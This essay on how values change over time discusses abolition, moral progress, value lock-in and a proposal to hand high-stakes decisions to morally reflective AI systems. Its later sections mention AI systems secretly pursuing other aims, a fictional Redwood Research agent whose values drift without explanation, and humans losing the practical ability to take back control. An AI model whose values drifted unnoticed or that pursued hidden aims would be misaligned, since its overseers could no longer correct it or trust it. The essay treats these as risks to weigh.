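Others trusted the AI systems to foresee the problem. They thought a system that understood people well wouldn't just accept whatever they said they wanted at the time. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and switch itself off. But foreseeing a change doesn't give the system a reason to prevent it. Suppose that after fifty steps it warns people that the founders would have hated the next one. If those people no longer share the founders' values, they can disregard the warning. It is useful only if the founders hear it or have told the system to keep giving weight to their opinion. By giving that instruction, the founders bind their descendants, much as the young Russian tried to bind his older self.

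A third commenter suspected that values change mainly because people discover inconsistencies in them, so the changes would stop once people had corrected those. The contributor replied that values also follow fashion, as the length of skirts does. Even if the commenter is right, the values might settle far from where they started. A society that values both loyalty to kin and equal treatment of strangers can become consistent by giving up either. If it has ten separate conflicts like this and can resolve each in two ways, it could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent sets of values, and the founders might detest most of them.

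### What abolition did to slaveholders' values

The opposite worry is that the founders' values may deserve to be replaced. Many slaveholders valued their power over other people and the way of life it supported, so abolition was a loss by their values. If their societies had applied the current-values standard, it seems they would have blocked a change that almost everyone now calls progress.

If a slaveholding society had judged abolition by its current values, the result would have depended on whose values it counted. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, enslaved people greatly outnumbered everyone else, and by their values abolition was an enormous gain. This standard protected slavery most easily when a society ignored enslaved people's values, as slaveholding societies did. But adding up everyone's current values could still favour slavery if the enslaved group were small enough and the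 rest of the population large enough and attached enough to slavery.

Some supporters of slavery were also mistaken about the facts. A man who cared about the welfare of all human beings, but believed that Africans were less than human, could turn against slavery by learning the truth, without changing what he valued for its own sake. But a man who knew exactly what enslaved people suffered and didn't mind would have had to start caring about their suffering, and his existing values might have given him no reason to want to.

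According to a 2021 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, asking whether there has been moral progress involves two questions: what would make a change count as progress, and whether any actual change has met that criterion. Most people are sure that abolition was progress, but philosophers disagree about what made it so.

Moral realists think that slavery was wrong whatever anyone thought of it, so on their view a slaveholder who came to hate it corrected an error. His earlier approval of slavery is no more a reason against the change than a false belief is a reason to reject the evidence against it. Realists then have to explain how people discover moral truths. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that realists take these truths to be at least somewhat accessible, though not necessarily to everyone at every time. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that people's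 gradual convergence on broadly liberal values is a sign that their moral knowledge is improving. Critics explain the convergence by ordinary social causes. If those causes would have made people liberal whether or not liberalism was correct, the trend alone is poor evidence that liberalism is correct.

People who rely on idealised values ask whether the slaveholder would have condemned slavery if he had been fully informed and had reflected carefully. If so, slavery was bad by a better version of his own values, and the change did him no wrong. This is plausible if he also believed in mercy and natural liberty. It is less certain if he believed in neither, and different ways of reflecting might lead him to different conclusions. People who hold this view must then accept that abolition may have been a real loss for him.

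Relativists hold that a change is good or bad only relative to some set of values. On this view, abolition was good by our values and bad by the slaveholder's, and there is no further fact about who is right. A relativist can still hate slavery and fight to end it, because it is bad by her own values. But when she calls the past few centuries progress, she means that people's values have come closer to hers. If slavery returned, its supporters could call that progress in the same sense.

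### Predicting what descendants will condemn

If earlier societies were wrong about slavery, ours may be making a mistake that will later seem just as obvious. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), the philosophers Danaher and Hopster identify eight answers to the question of what this prospect means for present morality. They don't argue for any of the answers, but compare them by how certain people are about the coming change, whether the answer concerns what to do or what to believe, and which views about ethics it assumes.

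A woman who is almost sure that her descendants will condemn eating meat might give it up in case they are right, or keep eating it with less confidence that it is acceptable. If she is a realist who trusts future people's judgement, she has a reason to do one or the other. If she is a relativist, her only reason may be the one anyone has to avoid being despised by their grandchildren. Someone who has no idea what future people will condemn can't adopt their view early, but she can avoid doing anything irreversible.

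A prediction about future values is evidence about morality only if people are more likely to condemn a practice when it really is wrong. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that eating meat is wrong, and a 90 per cent chance that her descendants will condemn it if it is. If they would be just as likely to condemn it if it were harmless, perhaps because cheap substitutes will have made disapproval easy, then learning that they do condemn it shouldn't change her mind. If the chance would then be only 30 per cent, the probability that it is wrong rises to

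(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

So she needs to know why values will change as well as how. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, argues that researchers should study the future of values systematically. Such research could improve her estimates of what people will condemn, and perhaps why, but she would still need a view on which causes of change lead people towards the truth.

### Accepting that values will change

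The economist Robin Hanson wrote that it would be acceptable, though not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. A critic on LessWrong called this attitude "value deathism". Deathism here means deciding that death must be good because nobody can avoid it. The critic thought people were making the same mistake about values, since whether we can prevent a change is a separate question from whether we should welcome it.

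The critic is right that an inevitable change may still be bad. But the comparison with death assumes that people's current values are only about how the world should turn out, not about who should decide. One participant in the discussion said he positively valued having future decisions made by people who had seen what the future was like and thought about it. If he means this, stopping his descendants from revising his opinions would go against one of his current values.

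Another participant said he valued any future that the people in it liked, provided they had come to like it through an honest process starting from us. The critic replied that a world with nobody in it would meet this condition, and doubted that anyone, on reflection, would care only whether future people were satisfied. Both objections work against someone who cares about nothing else. Most people who respect their descendants' judgement also care about other things, such as whether people torture each other. They can accept unfamiliar art, families and religions and still consider a future that brings back slavery a disaster.

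Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a change of values. Our ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, and one participant thought they would have approved if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. Another suggested treating a person's values as a complicated program whose output she discovers gradually. Then she learns what she valued all along when she hears a good moral argument, and her values change only if something rewrites the program. This would make much of what we call moral change harmless by earlier values. But nobody can inspect the program, so a society whose values had been rewritten could easily believe it had only come to understand them better.

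### Value lock-in

A society afraid of such rewriting might try to make its values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call an extreme form of this global value lock-in. It happens at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- **Before that time**, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values.
- **After that time**, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

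The philosopher Toby Ord earlier used "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding who must be able to make the change, which is hard when someone has built the actors to dislike changing. They acknowledge a weakness in their own definition, which covers both a ruler who hastily fixes his current opinions forever and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument and is unlikely to change only because it has already considered the arguments so carefully.

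They argue that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human would make lock-in feasible. People could store a detailed record of their values, or even whole artificial minds that hold them, and keep many copies in different places. An institution could restart a fresh copy whenever it faced a new kind of decision, or ask several copies and follow the majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted to the wrong answer, the majority would be wrong in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. Voting does not protect against an error that all the copies share, including one in the original values.

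Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution like this, if it dominated the world, could last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They are less certain that it could exclude every source of drift, and they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

If a slaveholding empire had been able to do this, abolition might never have come. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think it might be good for an institution to change only through a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would rule out change through bribery, invasion or random error. It wouldn't stop the series of popular improvements, though, because people would reflect on each one and vote for it.

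### Handing the decisions to reflective machines

Perhaps people should leave the reflection to AI systems that are better at it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral philosophy and revise their values as a result. People would first need to test the systems on less important decisions and have strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims. The systems would pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. Otherwise they would look for a compromise among the views people would reach on reflection.

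The case for this starts from the fact that every past society made terrible moral errors. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to make none. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice alone would help enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient.

One objection is that the AI systems might discover moral truths that people would hate. Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this by proposing a bargain in which people keep control of the solar system, where nearly everything they care about is, and the AI systems decide what to do with the rest of space. This would satisfy many people's current values, though not those of anyone horrified by what the systems did far away.

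Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the alternatives are no better by current values. Either people lock those values in, which would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs, or values will drift until they are alien to us anyway. Unguided drift will favour whatever values spread most efficiently, so change that follows moral reasons would be better. This argument avoids the mistake of value deathism, because it compares two kinds of change without calling either harmless. But it doesn't show that reflection would preserve more of what people now care about, since a capable system might reason its way further from our values in a year than we would drift in a thousand.

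Another argument is that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. This is as plausible for someone about to drink poison as it was for Lonnie and his milk, but much less plausible when the person's wiser self wants something the person can't understand, such as a world full of tiny mirrors. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if something is objectively worth caring about, people should care about it, and that few people believe in moral facts without caring what they are. The reply is strong if such facts exist and the systems can find them.

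But people would have to know that the systems had found them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and then asking the systems whether there are moral facts. One analogy compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But anyone can see who won a chess game. When a system announces a shocking moral conclusion, people have no such result to check, so they may find it hard to tell a brilliant discovery from a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral answers are harder to verify than those in many other fields, but expects that people can overcome this.

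A scenario from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows another difficulty. It describes Agent-0, an AI system whose long-term memory causes its dispositions to change. Sometimes Agent-0 decides to revise its values after thinking about moral philosophy. At other times it notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has changed, and it doesn't know why. The scenario is fictional, but the risk it describes is greater for systems that are supposed to change their minds. If people had built a system to keep its values fixed, they could treat any change as a fault. With a reflective system, they would have to work out whether each change came from a good argument or an accident, and the system might be as unsure as they were.

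Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading systems from several companies to agree before acting, and that a legal process could let humans take back control if the handover happened early. Agreement would be less reassuring if the systems had learned from similar material and shared the same mistakes. The legal process would help only while people still wanted to use it. After a few generations, voters would have grown up in a world arranged by the systems and might see nothing wrong with decisions that the people who wrote the law would have reversed at once.
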